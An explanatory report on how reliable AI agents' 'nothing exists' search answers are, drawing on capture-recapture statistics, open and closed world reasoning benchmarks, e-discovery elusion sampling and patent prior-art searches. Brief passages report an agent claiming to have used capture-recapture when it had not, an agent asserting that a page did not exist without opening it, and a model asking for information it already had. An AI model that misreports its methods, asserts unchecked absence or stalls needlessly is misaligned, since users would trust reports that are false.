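Spoor and colleagues warn that the estimate will be too low if items found by the first search are more likely than others to be found by the second, and too high if they are less likely. The next table shows the size of the error, assuming that 80 studies of drug A exist and that the agent always finds 30 of them and the librarian 24.

| Studies on both lists | Found in total | Estimated total | Estimated missing | Actually missing |
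|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 48 | 120 | 72 | 32 |
| 9 (independent searches) | 45 | 80 | 35 | 35 |
| 12 | 42 | 60 | 18 | 38 |
| 18 | 36 | 40 | 4 | 44 |
| 23 | 31 | 31 | under 1 | 49 |

The row with 18 shared studies has the same lists as the original example. The pharmacist would see lists of 30 and 24 studies, with 18 shared, whether 40 studies existed and the searches were independent or 80 existed and both searchers favoured the same ones. The pharmacist cannot tell these cases apart from two lists alone. In the second case, the two searches together found only 45% of the studies. If that is also their chance of finding a study of both drugs, the probability that one exists after a negative report is about 19%, not 4%.

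Dependence can arise even if neither searcher influences the other. Suppose there are 60 studies, 40 of them easy to find and 20 hard, perhaps because they have no abstract. Each search independently finds an easy study 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time. On average, each search finds 38 studies, and about 33 are on both lists. The formula gives a total of 44, and the searches have found 43 between them, so only one study appears to be missing when about 17 are.

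This is a realistic danger, since Ewald and colleagues found that database searches were much more likely to miss references without abstracts. Adding a third source does not fully solve the problem, because log-linear models also tend to be biased when some items are harder to find than others (Kurtz, *Smooth Post-Stratification for Multiple Capture-Recapture*). One remedy is to estimate each group separately, such as studies with and without abstracts, but the groups soon become too small.

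Mistakes in matching the lists can make the estimate too high or too low. If the agent lists a preprint and the librarian lists the journal version under another title, the comparison may count them as two studies. Three such errors would reduce the overlap in the original example from 18 to 15 and raise the estimate from 40 to 48. Treating two different studies with similar titles as one would increase the overlap and lower the estimate.

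The method also assumes that the set of studies stays the same between searches. If the librarian searches two months after the agent, some of the studies she finds may have been published after the agent's search, which lowers the overlap and makes the estimate too high. The pharmacist can check the dates in the search records to see whether this could have happened, and can remove studies published between the two searches before she compares the lists.

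### Repeated searches by AI

Running the same AI agent twice is an easy way to get a second search, but both runs use the same index, and usually the same model and the same habits in choosing search terms. Suppose the index contains only 50 of 80 relevant studies, and each run independently finds 60% of those 50. Each run returns 30 studies, 18 are on both lists, and the formula gives a total of 50, which is correct for the index. The two runs have found 42 studies between them, so the estimate suggests that eight are missing, but 38 of the 80 are.

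Two different models with the same index have the same problem, as did the agents in PatentAgentBench, which all shared one search service.

Runs of one AI tool can differ a lot. Dathe, Hoffmann and Mangold (2026), in *Useful for Exploration, Risky for Precision*, found that AI literature-review tools had low reproducibility and gave little information about which sources and databases they used. Differences between runs don't show that the runs are independent, because they can arise by chance among the papers the tool can reach, while every run still misses the papers it can't.

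The best recent measurement of overlap between AI search engines is Tannenbaum's *Scoring With the Engine* (2026), which compared the pages that ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Google and Perplexity cited for 15 prompts on 6 June 2026. Its main measure was Jaccard similarity, the number of pages that both engines cited divided by the number that either cited. The similarity between engines averaged 0.8%, and 85% of the comparisons had no page in common. The similarity between an engine's citations and its own from the day before averaged 33%.

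These figures allow a rough test of the shortcut. Two equally long lists with a similarity of 33% share about half their pages, so capture-recapture would estimate the total at about twice the length of one list. But the four engines together cited between 2.3 and 8.8 times as many pages as one engine, depending on the engine. Repeating the search on one engine would therefore have underestimated even the number of pages that the four engines cited between them.

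The engines cite a selection of relevant pages, not all of them, so the low overlap does not show that they missed anything important. Tannenbaum works for a company that monitors AI citations, and all 15 prompts were about software for AI search visibility, a topic with many interchangeable web pages. He also counted two pages as the same only if their addresses matched exactly. Similarity between engines rose to 2.7% when he compared websites instead of pages. The overlap for appellate decisions or clinical studies could be much higher.

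Other audits also find limited overlap. Tannenbaum summarises work by Grossman and colleagues (2026), who ran 11,500 queries through Google's ordinary search, its AI Overviews and Gemini, and found an average similarity below 20%. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) compared the websites cited by the web and app versions of four Chinese services. For lists of equal length, similarity ranged from 19% for Qwen to 55% for Doubao, so two versions of one product can cite different websites.

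For Doubao and DeepSeek, 73% to 79% of the websites in the shorter list also appeared in the longer one. Overlap like this can easily make capture-recapture underestimate how much is missing. If one search finds 30 studies and the other finds 20 of the same 30 and nothing else, the formula estimates a total of 30 × 20/20 = 30, which suggests that none are missing. But the second search may be a weaker version of the first that misses the same studies.

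Agreement between readers raises a similar problem. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) reports that four screening workflows all dropped the same 209 records, 18.5% of the collection. A later run with GPT-5.4 kept 13 of them. The researchers reread those 13 and judged 11 clearly irrelevant, but they would have retrieved the full text of the other two. Nobody established whether those two were eligible.

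An agent may also claim to have used capture-recapture when it has not. In a task from *Apodex Discovery* (2026), an agent was told to use capture-recapture to estimate how many unique high-value documents several sources contained. It named the method but only scaled up the results from small samples. It had already downloaded the digital fingerprints it needed to match duplicates but did not use them. A program that reviewed the agent's record caught the omission. The corrected run gave a better estimate but spent more of the budget on measurement. A user can check whether an agent used the method by asking for the two lists and the number of matches.

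### Choosing a second search

The second search should be unlikely to miss items for the same reasons as the first. Another model, or new instructions to the same model, may help if the first search used too few synonyms, but neither will help if the index lacks the study. Searching a different index can help then, as CINAHL did in the trauma review.

Citation tracing can help find studies whose titles and abstracts use unexpected words, because it follows references instead of matching text. In the hepatitis B review, reference lists and contacts supplied 13 of the 34 studies that the database search missed. But if the librarian starts from the papers that the agent found, her results will depend on the agent's. She could get a fairer estimate by starting from a textbook chapter or an older review.

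A human searcher and an agent may each notice things that the other misses. GPT-5 found published solutions to Erdős problems that people had missed, and human auditors found four earlier solutions that Aletheia had missed. To keep the searches independent, the librarian should not see the agent's queries or results until she has finished her own search, and she should use a different index where possible.

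A search in another language could find studies that every English search would miss, but including it can make the estimate useless. If a search of English sources finds 30 studies and a search of Japanese sources finds 10, with only one in common, the formula gives a total of 300. The lists barely overlap because the searches cover different material, so the overlap is little help in estimating how much either search missed. The pharmacist should still read the Japanese studies. To estimate how many remain, she would need two searches of the Japanese sources and two of the English ones, with a separate calculation for each pair.

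## The view that only full coverage of a defined collection supports "none exists"

An overlap calculation can give an estimate of zero missing studies, but its margin of error usually includes the possibility of at least one. A stricter view avoids estimates and allows a searcher to say "none exists" only if the evidence is complete and covers the whole scope of the question. Otherwise the answer is "unknown", however hard the searcher looked.

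Min and colleagues state the rule formally, writing *S*(*q*) for the scope of the question and *S*(*E*) for the scope of the evidence. If nothing in the evidence supports a "yes", then "no" is justified only if the evidence includes everything within *S*(*E*) and *S*(*E*) covers everything the question asks about (*S*(*q*) ⊆ *S*(*E*)). They call a "no" that breaks this rule over-closure, and an "unknown" where the rule allows a "no" under-closure.

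### Closed and open worlds

The rule draws on a distinction from database theory. If a passenger's name isn't on the list for a flight, the airline concludes that the passenger has no seat. This is the closed-world assumption, under which any statement missing from a database is treated as false. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter described it in the late 1970s. *Towards A More Reasonable Semantic Web* (2024) quotes him as writing that the assumption admits some answers "as a result of failure to find a proof".

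Under the open-world assumption, a statement missing from a database may be true or false. *Machine Knowledge* (2020) gives the example of a database with 500 Bob Dylan songs and nothing about who wrote the anthem of Vanuatu. If someone asks whether Dylan wrote it, a program under this assumption must answer "don't know", even though the idea is absurd. It could answer "no" if the database listed another composer.

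Many collections need both assumptions, a mixture that *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) calls a partial-closed-world assumption. A hospital's dispensing records might be complete for drugs its own pharmacy supplied but not for drugs patients bought elsewhere. If a patient's record doesn't mention ibuprofen, a pharmacist can conclude that the hospital never supplied it, but not that the patient never took it. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) applies the same principle to an agent that carries out tasks in a text-based simulated household. The agent concludes that an object isn't in a container only after it has opened the container and received a complete list of the contents, and it concludes nothing about the rest of the house.

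Medical research is an open world, because no list includes every study. Under the strict view, an agent should therefore never tell the pharmacist that no study exists. This protects her from false certainty but discards useful information. Suppose she starts with a 30% chance that a study exists. If a search with a 95% chance of detecting such a study finds nothing, the chance that one exists falls to about 2%. If the search had a broken filter, the chance stays at 30%. Under the strict view, the answer is "unknown" in both cases, although she could reasonably act on the first result but not the second.

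### Three lists with the same titles

Min and colleagues illustrate the rule with an invented conference, MLConf 2024. The question is whether any paper there, in any track, had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. A reader could receive the same titles, none of which contains the phrase, from three different sources:

| Source of the titles | Complete for its own scope? | Covers every track? | Justified answer |
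|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 results of a keyword search of all tracks | No | No | Unknown |
| Official index of main-track titles | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Official index of all titles at the conference | Yes | Yes | No |

The keyword search might have ranked a matching title 21st, and the main-track index would leave out a matching workshop paper. The reader can't tell from the titles which answer is right, because that depends on how the list was compiled.

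The main-track index does justify the smaller claim that no main-track paper had the phrase in its title. A searcher can often justify a "no" by narrowing the question until a complete source covers it. The law firm can't list every appellate decision in the country, but it may be able to get a full list of one court's decisions over ten years and read them all. It could then say that this court did not refuse to enforce the clause in that period. Whether the client can use such a narrow answer depends on which courts matter to the case.

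Even a search of the full conference index checks only titles, and a paper on the subject could have a title that uses other words. The index may also have errors. Min and colleagues say that their "certified" negative answers hold only as far as the stated coverage does. So even under the strict view, someone must still judge whether a source is complete.

### How well language models follow the rule

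CROWN-QA, a benchmark that Min and colleagues published in August 2026, tests whether language models can make this distinction. It has 5,000 synthetic items in 2,500 pairs. The items in each pair share the same question and facts, but the evidence covers the question in only one. Another 1,599 items use real conference proceedings and drug labels. No item contains evidence for a "yes", so the model has to choose between "no" and "unknown".

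The next table gives the results for the synthetic items. The first number in each cell is the over-closure rate, the percentage of "unknown" items that the model answered with "no". The second is the under-closure rate, the percentage of "no" items that it answered with "unknown".

| Model | No special instructions | Rule stated, with step-by-step reasoning | Rule stated, with "unknown" as the default |
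|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.2 / 21.6 | 27.9 / 4.4 | 13.0 / 30.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.8 / 11.8 | 12.4 / 7.8 | 12.1 / 21.7 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.0 / 0.9 | 24.8 / 4.9 | 31.0 / 6.8 |

Min and colleagues conclude that prompting mostly replaces one kind of error with the other. In the clearest example, asking Qwen to check its own answer lowered its over-closure to 8.8% but raised its under-closure to 42.3%. The conclusion slightly understates the benefit of the prompt that stated the rule and asked for step-by-step reasoning, which reduced both kinds of error for Qwen and Haiku compared with no special instructions. But the request for reasoning did not lower Qwen's over-closure, which was already 26.9% with the rule alone.

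No instruction got the models to reliably recognise incomplete lists when the text did not say they were incomplete. In some pairs, only the type of source implied whether the list was complete. Across the main prompts, the models were right on 82% to 100% of the complete lists in these pairs, but on at most 28% of the partial ones. Stating the rule and asking for reasoning gave nearly perfect results where the text said whether a list was complete, but Haiku was still right on only 22% of the implied partial lists. The labels come from the program that generated the items, and human readers might also find some of the implied cases ambiguous. But search results usually resemble the implied partial lists, since few tools display a warning that they have returned only part of what exists.

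Results on the real documents were similar. When Haiku was given an incomplete list of titles from two sets of proceedings, it correctly answered "unknown" 20% of the time without special instructions and 28% with the rule and reasoning. With a complete list for just one of the two sets, it scored 63% without special instructions and 98% with the rule and reasoning, so it can evidently compare two scopes when the text states them. When Haiku was given one subsection of a drug label's warnings and asked about all of them, it was right only 41% of the time without special instructions. Qwen, given the rule but not asked to reason, answered "unknown" to every question about the proceedings, including those that had a complete list.

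These are small models, and larger ones make different mistakes. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tested six models on 320 short scenarios, each under an open-world rule, a closed-world rule and a mixed rule. In one scenario, software may go live if it has passed its tests and been approved. The record shows that it passed but contains nothing about approval. Whether "it may go live" is false or unknown depends on which kinds of statement the prompt declares complete.

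Under the mixed rule, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5 always answered "unknown" when the relevant information was incomplete. When the prompt declared the information complete, which made "false" the correct answer, DeepSeek gave that answer only 62% of the time and Mistral only 57%. Llama 4 Maverick was right in over 99% of both kinds of case, while the smaller Llama 4 Scout answered "false" in only 5% of the cases where it was correct. When Belardinelli and colleagues turned the questions into decisions, DeepSeek V4 Pro was also too cautious, asking for more information in 22% of the cases where it already had enough to refuse.

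ClosureBench always states which information is complete, so it does not show whether larger models would recognise an implied gap. Neither benchmark included a flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Even a larger model can wrongly conclude that something doesn't exist when it has to do the searching itself. In a case from *GroundEval*, an agent running DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to say whether anyone had created a certain page in a company's internal documents. It answered that there was no such page. The page did exist, and it was one of eleven items the test had listed in advance as places to look, but the agent never opened it. Two other models, which saw the question and the answer but not the search, scored the answer 0.85 and 0.9 out of 1. On 39 questions of this type, the agent's average answer score was 0.36 with search tools and 0.49 without them, when it could only guess. One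 researcher built the test around a simulated company, so the scores may not carry over to real ones. But the list of required places is a practical way to apply the rule that only full coverage of a defined collection supports "none exists".

Designers of other systems have had to state the rule explicitly. *LLMpedia* (2026) instructs its fact-checking model never to treat a claim as refuted because the evidence doesn't mention it, and warns that a model without this rule confuses missing evidence with refutation. Some tests reward the opposite. In one task in *From Intent to Evidence* (2026), an agent must conclude that a report does not exist after a broad search finds no references to it. The task is meant to stop agents from inventing the contents of fake reports, but the answer "I found no such report" would do that without claiming that the report doesn't exist.

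### Sampling what the search left out

A complete collection supports "none exists" only if the searcher reads all of it. The survey of open-world knowledge bases treats completeness as a yes-or-no version of recall, in which a result is complete only if its recall is 100%. Lawyers who must search millions of documents accept less than 100% recall. They read a random sample of the documents that the search left out to estimate the elusion rate, which is the share of those documents that are relevant.

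Suppose an investigator has the complete archive of a company's emails and wants to know whether anyone leaked the hinge design. An agent searches the archive and returns none of its 200,000 emails. The investigator then reads 1,500 of them at random and finds nothing relevant either.

If the true elusion rate is *e*, the chance that *n* random emails include no relevant one is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. As with the bounds for seeds, setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% limit, here an upper one:

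(1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *e*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *e* is small, ln(1 − *e*) is close to −*e*, so

*e* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 1,500 emails it gives 3/1,500, or 0.2%, which is 400 emails in a collection of 200,000. The true number may well be zero, but the sample can't rule out several hundred. The next table shows how likely such a sample is to include a relevant email, and how large it would have to be for a 95% chance of including one.

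| Relevant emails among the 200,000 | Chance that a sample of 1,500 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75% | 190,000 |
| 10 | 7% | about 52,000 |
| 100 | 53% | about 5,900 |
| 400 | 95% | about 1,500 |

If the investigator thinks there is a 30% chance that one leaked email exists, finding none in a sample of 1,500 emails lowers that chance only to 29.8%. The same result is, however, good evidence against widespread discussion of a leak.

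The sample is more useful when the search has found something. If the agent had found 3,600 relevant emails and missed at most 400, its recall would be at least 90%. When it has found none, the same limit does not help estimate recall, which would be zero if even one relevant email existed.

According to ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, e-discovery practitioners often prefer elusion samples, which are random samples of the discarded documents, when relevant documents are rare, because estimating recall directly would require too much reading. But these samples can easily miss rare documents. Sidley, a law firm, describes a dispute in Illinois in which the plaintiff sampled 2,397 discarded documents and found two relevant ones, a rate of 0.08%. The defendant then asked for one more query on the discarded documents. It returned 28, all of which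 the plaintiff judged relevant. The query found relevant documents with less reading than the random sample did, but the two results are compatible, since at the sampled rate about 34,000 discarded documents would contain 28 relevant ones.

A random sample has the advantage that reviewers can calculate its uncertainty. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) point out that most rules for deciding when to stop a machine-assisted review lack valid statistical guarantees. Their own rules use a random sample, as the target method does.

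### Lawyers who thought they had found enough

Without a sample, searchers can badly misjudge how much they have missed. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested two lawyers defending a company in a large lawsuit. The database held the full text of nearly 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages. The lawyers made 51 requests, which two paralegals who knew the case translated into queries. The lawyers wanted at least 75% of the relevant documents and could ask for as many further searches as they liked. Each request ended only when a lawyer stated in writing that he or she was satisfied.

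For the 40 requests that Blair and Maron scored, recall averaged 20% and ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. The lawyers had little reason to be suspicious, because on average 79% of the documents they received were relevant, and they could not tell how many relevant documents the searches had missed.

Different wording caused many of the misses. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident, but people involved in it had called it an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting began, "We all know why we're here". One device appeared in the documents under five different names. The researchers spent more than 40 hours tracing them and stopped only because they ran out of time. Salton (1986) notes that the system let users add synonyms to a query, but the users had to think of them.

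The paralegals also had to keep their results short enough to read, so they joined more words with AND. Blair and Maron calculate how much this reduces the share of relevant documents retrieved. Suppose a searcher has a 70% chance of choosing each word and a relevant document has a 70% chance of containing it. If these chances are independent, a query that joins five words will retrieve 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%, of the relevant documents. Queries with four or five words were common in the experiment.

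Blair and Maron could not sample the whole database, because fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant to most requests. They sampled the parts where they expected to find the most missed documents. Any relevant documents elsewhere went uncounted, so the recall figures are upper limits. The work took six months and cost almost half a million dollars.

The experiment shows that the full coverage required by the strict view does not guarantee a thorough search. The database held every document in the collection, but the searchers still missed most of what they wanted. The experiment is weaker evidence about negative reports, because the lowest recall was 2.8%. Each of the 40 searches therefore found something, and none would have led the lawyers to say that nothing existed. A language model may also think of more synonyms than the paralegals did.

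### Relevant documents among the rejects

An elusion sample usually covers only the documents that nobody reviewed. A search can also lose a document that someone opened and wrongly rejected. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* shows how much this can matter with an invented review of five million documents:

| Group | Documents | Sampled | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
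|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Reviewers marked not relevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Nobody reviewed | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

A lawyer who samples only the last group will assume that all 250,000 documents marked relevant really are, and will estimate recall as 250,000/330,000, or 76%. With all three samples, the estimate is 225,000/605,000, or 37%.

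The 40% error rate among the rejected documents makes the example extreme, but measured differences can be nearly as large. ACEDS cites a 2024 comparison by Maura Grossman and four colleagues in which the elusion method gave a recall of 94% when a fuller sample gave 65%, and 91% when the fuller sample gave 55%. Courts in two US cases, one involving Uber and the other insulin prices, have required samples from all three groups. The article's author advises plaintiffs, who tend to benefit from stricter checks on what a company hands over.

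In *Gen AI TAR*, the analyst Neil Cameron describes a study that the law firm Redgrave published in June 2026. A team of 24 people reviewed 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid manufacturer Mallinckrodt, using software that chose which documents they saw next. A sample of the documents that the software had set aside (an elusion sample) contained nothing relevant, so the team's estimated recall was 100%, but a random sample of the whole collection gave an estimate of 64%. The difference came from relevant documents that the reviewers had opened and marked as not relevant.

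An agent that reports "none" has rejected everything it opened, so the rejects are a natural place to start checking. This is often quick. The search in the pharmacist's example record returned only 42 records, so she could reread them all without sampling.

### Having a model read every document

An elusion sample may still be needed when a model reads every document it receives, because it may not receive the whole collection. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) discusses *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, in which LinkedIn used an AI tool to decide which documents were relevant but gave it only those returned by 25 search terms. The plaintiffs objected that this would remove relevant documents. In June 2026 the court allowed it, because processing several terabytes would be expensive and nobody had shown that the terms were too narrow. The court also refused to make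 LinkedIn disclose its elusion estimates. A keyword filter of this kind could exclude a memo about an "unfortunate situation" before a model reads it.

The Redgrave study tested the same AI tool, Relativity aiR, without such a filter. The tool reviewed all 45,004 documents and found 88% of the relevant ones, compared with 64% for the human team. It took 18 hours of one lawyer's time instead of 1,123 hours of the team's, but flagged more irrelevant documents. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the collection contains a single relevant document, and each method's chance of finding it equals its recall. A report that nothing was found would lower that 30% to about 13% if it came from the team and about 5% if it came from the tool.

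The 88% is uncertain. The researchers measured it against one expert's review of 1,000 random documents, of which he marked 73 as relevant. With so few relevant documents, sampling error alone means the true recall could be anywhere from about 78% to 93%. The researchers also showed the expert the AI's reasoning on 151 documents he had marked as not relevant, and he changed his mind about ten and called another six borderline. If those ten changes were right, he had missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12%. Cameron objects that nobody checked whether the AI had corrected the expert or merely persuaded him.

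The task was also hard. Redgrave LLP says it deliberately chose a difficult set of documents, and a document counted as relevant only if it bore on whether the company had complied with rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. A model might do better on a simpler question, such as whether an email has a drawing of the hinge attached.

Other tests also show that reading everything doesn't prevent misses. In OverclaimBench, the agents that accessed every file still missed about a third of the planted defects. Repeating the work with another model may not help if both misjudge the same documents. All four screening workflows in the scoping review dropped the same 209 records.

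Someone therefore still has to check the documents the model rejects, but a random sample is a poor way to find one rare document. If a model rejected all 200,000 of the investigator's emails, and a person then read 1,500 of them at random and found nothing relevant, there could again be up to about 400 relevant emails among the rest. Testing the model on known or planted emails would better show whether it recognises relevant ones.

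The investigator could also read the rejected emails that the model came closest to accepting. According to Berman and colleagues, Relativity aiR produces a relevance score for each document and a counterargument to its own decision. Suppose that a leaked email, if wrongly rejected, has a 60% chance of being among the 1,500 highest-scoring rejects. The model's negative report has already lowered the chance of a leak from 30% to about 5%. Reading those 1,500 emails and finding nothing would lower it to about 2%, whereas reading 1,500 random rejects and finding nothing would leave it at about 5%. Blair and Maron also sampled the most promising parts of the database. Such a sample puts no upper limit on how many relevant documents remain unread, in this case among the other 198,500 emails.

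## The view that absence is a presumption others may rebut

A patent office can't read everything ever published before it grants a patent, and a judge can't read every decision before ruling on a point of law. Instead, they rely on a search that meets a reasonable standard, keep a record, and let someone with a motive to look harder challenge the result. On this view, a negative report need only support a presumption that nothing relevant exists, which holds until somebody produces something the search missed.

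The presumption can have legal force. US law presumes that a granted patent is valid, so a competitor who thinks the examiner missed prior art has to find it and prove that it invalidates the patent. Whether an AI agent's claim that nothing exists should be presumed correct in the same way depends on how much such searches miss and whether anyone will look again.

### How a patent examiner searches

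Suppose the inventor applies for a patent on a folding-screen hinge with three features: two plates, gears that make the plates turn together, and a spring that holds the screen half open. The examiner first splits the claim into these features, because a single earlier document that shows all three defeats the claim's novelty. The search chapter of the US Patent and Trademark Office's manual for examiners (USPTO, 2014) also covers equivalents, such as a clip that does the spring's job, and analogous arts. These are other fields that deal with a similar problem, which here might include spectacle frames and laptop lids.

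The examiner next decides where to look before choosing the search tools, according to BlueIron's *MPEP § 904.02* (2026), an annotated copy of part of the manual. Three kinds of search complement one another. A word search for "hinge" may miss documents that say "pivot assembly". A search by classification code finds documents that a patent office has filed under the same subject, whatever words they use. Following citations leads from one relevant patent to the patents it cites and the later ones that cite it.

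Under the manual's rule, reproduced in BlueIron's *MPEP § 904.02(a)*, a thorough search need only consider each area where the examiner is likely to find pertinent prior art. When the classification code that fits a patent application as a whole doesn't fit what its claims cover, examiners may skip areas with a low probability of containing the best references, according to USPTO's *904.02(a) Classified Search* (2022). A search that meets this standard can still miss a document in an unlikely place, as can one that meets the courts' test for government records.

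The European Patent Office (EPO) gives every document in its search report a category letter, as EPO's *9.2 Categories of documents (X, Y, P, A, D, etc.)* explains. For the hinge, three of the letters might work as follows:

| Invented document | What it shows | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Patent for a laptop hinge | All three features | X: defeats the claim on its own |
| Patent for a spectacle hinge | Plates and gears | Y: defeats the claim if combined with the next document |
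| Patent for a desk lamp | A spring that holds a joint half open | Y: defeats the claim if combined with the previous document |
| Patent for a door hinge | Two plates | A: background only |

A search report that lists only A documents is the closest a patent office usually comes to a negative report. It is more useful than the agent's "none exists" because the inventor can read the closest documents the examiner found. If the closest is a door hinge, the inventor might suspect that the examiner didn't search folding electronics. An agent could also list the closest documents it found.

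USPTO examiners must also record where and when they searched, and an update should include the databases, queries and classifications of the original search. USPTO's *Revised Procedure for Recording Search* (2011) set out to replace a procedure under which examiners made the same entry whether they had looked through a whole class or only at the documents in it that matched a text query. A reader might have thought an examiner had checked every document in a class of hinges when he had checked only those that mentioned a "folding screen".

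If an application is too unclear for a meaningful search of everything it claims, the EPO asks the applicant what to search. If the answer doesn't resolve the problem, the EPO issues either a partial search report or a declaration that a meaningful search was impossible. A reader can then tell whether the office searched and found only background or could not search part of the application. The reader can't tell this from the agent's sentence "no prior art exists".

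Two offices that examine the same invention often cite different documents, partly because their examiners read different languages and may be examining different versions of the claims. An examiner who has found one document that defeats a claim also has little reason to list more. US applicants must disclose relevant prior art that they know of, which lengthens the US list. Both offices can use an earlier patent application that was still secret when the inventor filed, but the EPO can use it only to attack novelty, while the USPTO can also combine it with other documents to show that an invention was obvious. Little overlap between the two lists is therefore weak evidence that either office missed anything, and an estimate of the number of missing documents based on that overlap could be much too high.

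### Prior art that examiners had not cited

Challenges to granted patents show some of what examiners miss. In the US, a competitor can ask for an inter partes review, in which the patent office's judges reconsider a patent in light of earlier patents and printed publications. The USPTO's *A study of unpatentability findings in inter partes review* (2024) examined the 166 patents for which these judges found at least one independent claim unpatentable in 2021. The decisions rested on 304 grounds, and for 93% of those grounds the challenger relied on at least one document that nobody had cited during the original examination.

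Yelderman (2019), in *Prior Art in Inter Partes Review*, found a similar share in an earlier set of decisions that cancelled claims in 283 patents. New documents played a part in 89% of the cancellations. He warns against using his data to fault examiners or judge patent quality in general. He adds that challengers may prefer new documents because they expect judges to be less willing to review a patent over documents the examiner already considered.

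Neither percentage measures how often searches fail. Suppose examiners grant 1,000 patents, missing a damaging document for 10 and misjudging a document they found for one more. If challengers get all 11 cancelled, 91% of the cancellations will rest on documents the examiners missed, although the search failed for only 1% of the patents.

Challenged patents are also unusual. The USPTO reports that competitors challenge only a very small percentage of patents, and that those patents had an average of 218 cited documents, compared with about 56 for patents in general. The study left out every review in which the challenger lost. Over the first 12 years of the procedure, challengers fully invalidated only 10% of the patents they challenged.

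German figures look much worse, partly because they count only cases that reached a judgment. *Why most patents are invalid*, a summary from the Technical University of Munich, reports that 45% of these judgments from 2010 to 2012 invalidated the whole patent and 33% invalidated part of it. The published version of the study it summarises, Joachim Henkel and Hans Zischka's *How many patents are truly valid?* (2019), identifies incomplete searches during examination as the main cause of invalidity.

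Henkel and Zischka argue that patents chosen at random would do about as badly. Their reason, given in an earlier UNU-MERIT abstract, *Why most patents are invalid*, is that more than half of the challenges end without a decision, and the patents that do reach one tend to be the stronger ones. Their model, fitted to 305 decisions, predicted that courts would at least partly invalidate about 83% of randomly drawn patents.

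The patent attorney Aloys Hüttermann draws the opposite conclusion from another kind of selection. IPKat's *Are most patents in Germany valid after all?* (2016) reports his observation that defendants challenge validity in only about half of German infringement cases. If the patents in the other half are valid, the share that holds up is about 60%, not 20%. But a defendant may have other reasons not to challenge a patent, such as a cheap settlement or a good argument that its product doesn't infringe. The true share of invalid patents could therefore fall within a wide range, and so could the share of examiners' searches that missed something.

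### A second search for the same documents

The USPTO study also measured how hard the missing documents were to find. For 133 of the grounds that rested entirely on new documents, the main document was a US patent or published application. Reviewers first reran the original examiner's search with current tools. They then did a fresh search without reading the judges' decision, and if that failed, they read the decision and tried again. A document counted as found if it appeared in a set of fewer than 500 results.

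| Search | Documents found, out of 133 |
|---|---|
| Original examiner's search, rerun with current tools | 18 (14%) |
| Fresh search, without reading the decision | 71 (53%) |
| Further documents found after reading the decision | 26 (20%) |
| Still not found | 36 (27%) |

The low figure for the original search is expected because the study included only documents that had not come up during examination. The fresh search is more informative. It found 57 of the 115 documents that the rerun search missed, about half. A second searcher with a different strategy can therefore find much of what a first search misses.

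That share may be too high. The reviewers presumably knew that each search had a damaging document to find, which an ordinary searcher wouldn't know. They also got credit if the document appeared anywhere in a set of up to 499 results, where a tired examiner might miss it. And US patents are among the easiest documents to search for.

The USPTO describes the 47% of documents that the fresh searches missed as outside an examiner's reasonable field of search. This reasoning is largely circular, since the office's own reviewers set the standard by failing to find the documents. The standard may be fair to an examiner, who has about 17 hours for the whole application, while a challenger may spend eight to ten days on the search alone. But a competitor can still use any of these documents to cancel the inventor's patent.

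Classification codes explain some of the difficulty. Of 110 documents that had codes, 42 (38%) shared none with the patent they helped to defeat, so a search limited to the patent's codes would have missed them. The study's breakdown of search success by code is unreliable, because its report that fresh searches found 87 of these 110 documents is hard to reconcile with only 71 successes in all 133 searches.

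A US patent application normally stays secret for 18 months, but once published it counts as prior art from the day its owner filed it. An agent could therefore search perfectly on the day an inventor files and still be wrong about whether prior art exists. Yelderman found that between 26% and 38% of cancellations cited at least one patent or application that counted as prior art only because of this rule. Searching again later helps, because the US patent documents that cancellations relied on were almost always public by the time the challenged patent issued.

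### Should patent offices search longer?

Lemley (2001), in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, argued that a patent office should not try to find all relevant prior art. He estimated that at most about 2% of patents lead to a lawsuit and only about 5% lead to either a lawsuit or a royalty-bearing license. Most of the effort of a more exhaustive search would therefore go into patents that nobody ever uses against anyone. At the 2% rate, spending 18 extra hours on every patent takes as much time as spending 900 extra hours on each litigated one.

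Lemley estimated the costs and savings of doubling the average of 18 hours that an examiner spends on each application. He put the annual cost at $1.52 billion, mainly because he expected applicants' costs to rise by half. He assumed that the office would grant 10% fewer patents and that spending on litigation and licensing would fall by the same share, saving $262 million. Even if the extra hours eliminated every patent that courts would otherwise have held invalid, which he put at 46% of those litigated to judgment, the saving would be only $1.21 billion.

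Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, replaced several of his guesses with estimates from 3.9 million applications. US examiners get less time per application when they are promoted, so the two researchers compared the same examiner's work before and after promotion. With less time, examiners granted more patents, and those patents more often ended up in court. The European and Japanese offices were also less likely to allow the same inventions, which suggests that the extra US patents were weaker.

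| Estimated effect of doubling examination time | Lemley | Frakes and Wasserman |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in patents granted | 10% | 27% |
| Reduction in litigation costs | 10% | 44% |
| Annual cost | $1.52 billion | $660 million |
| Annual savings | $262 million | $904 million |

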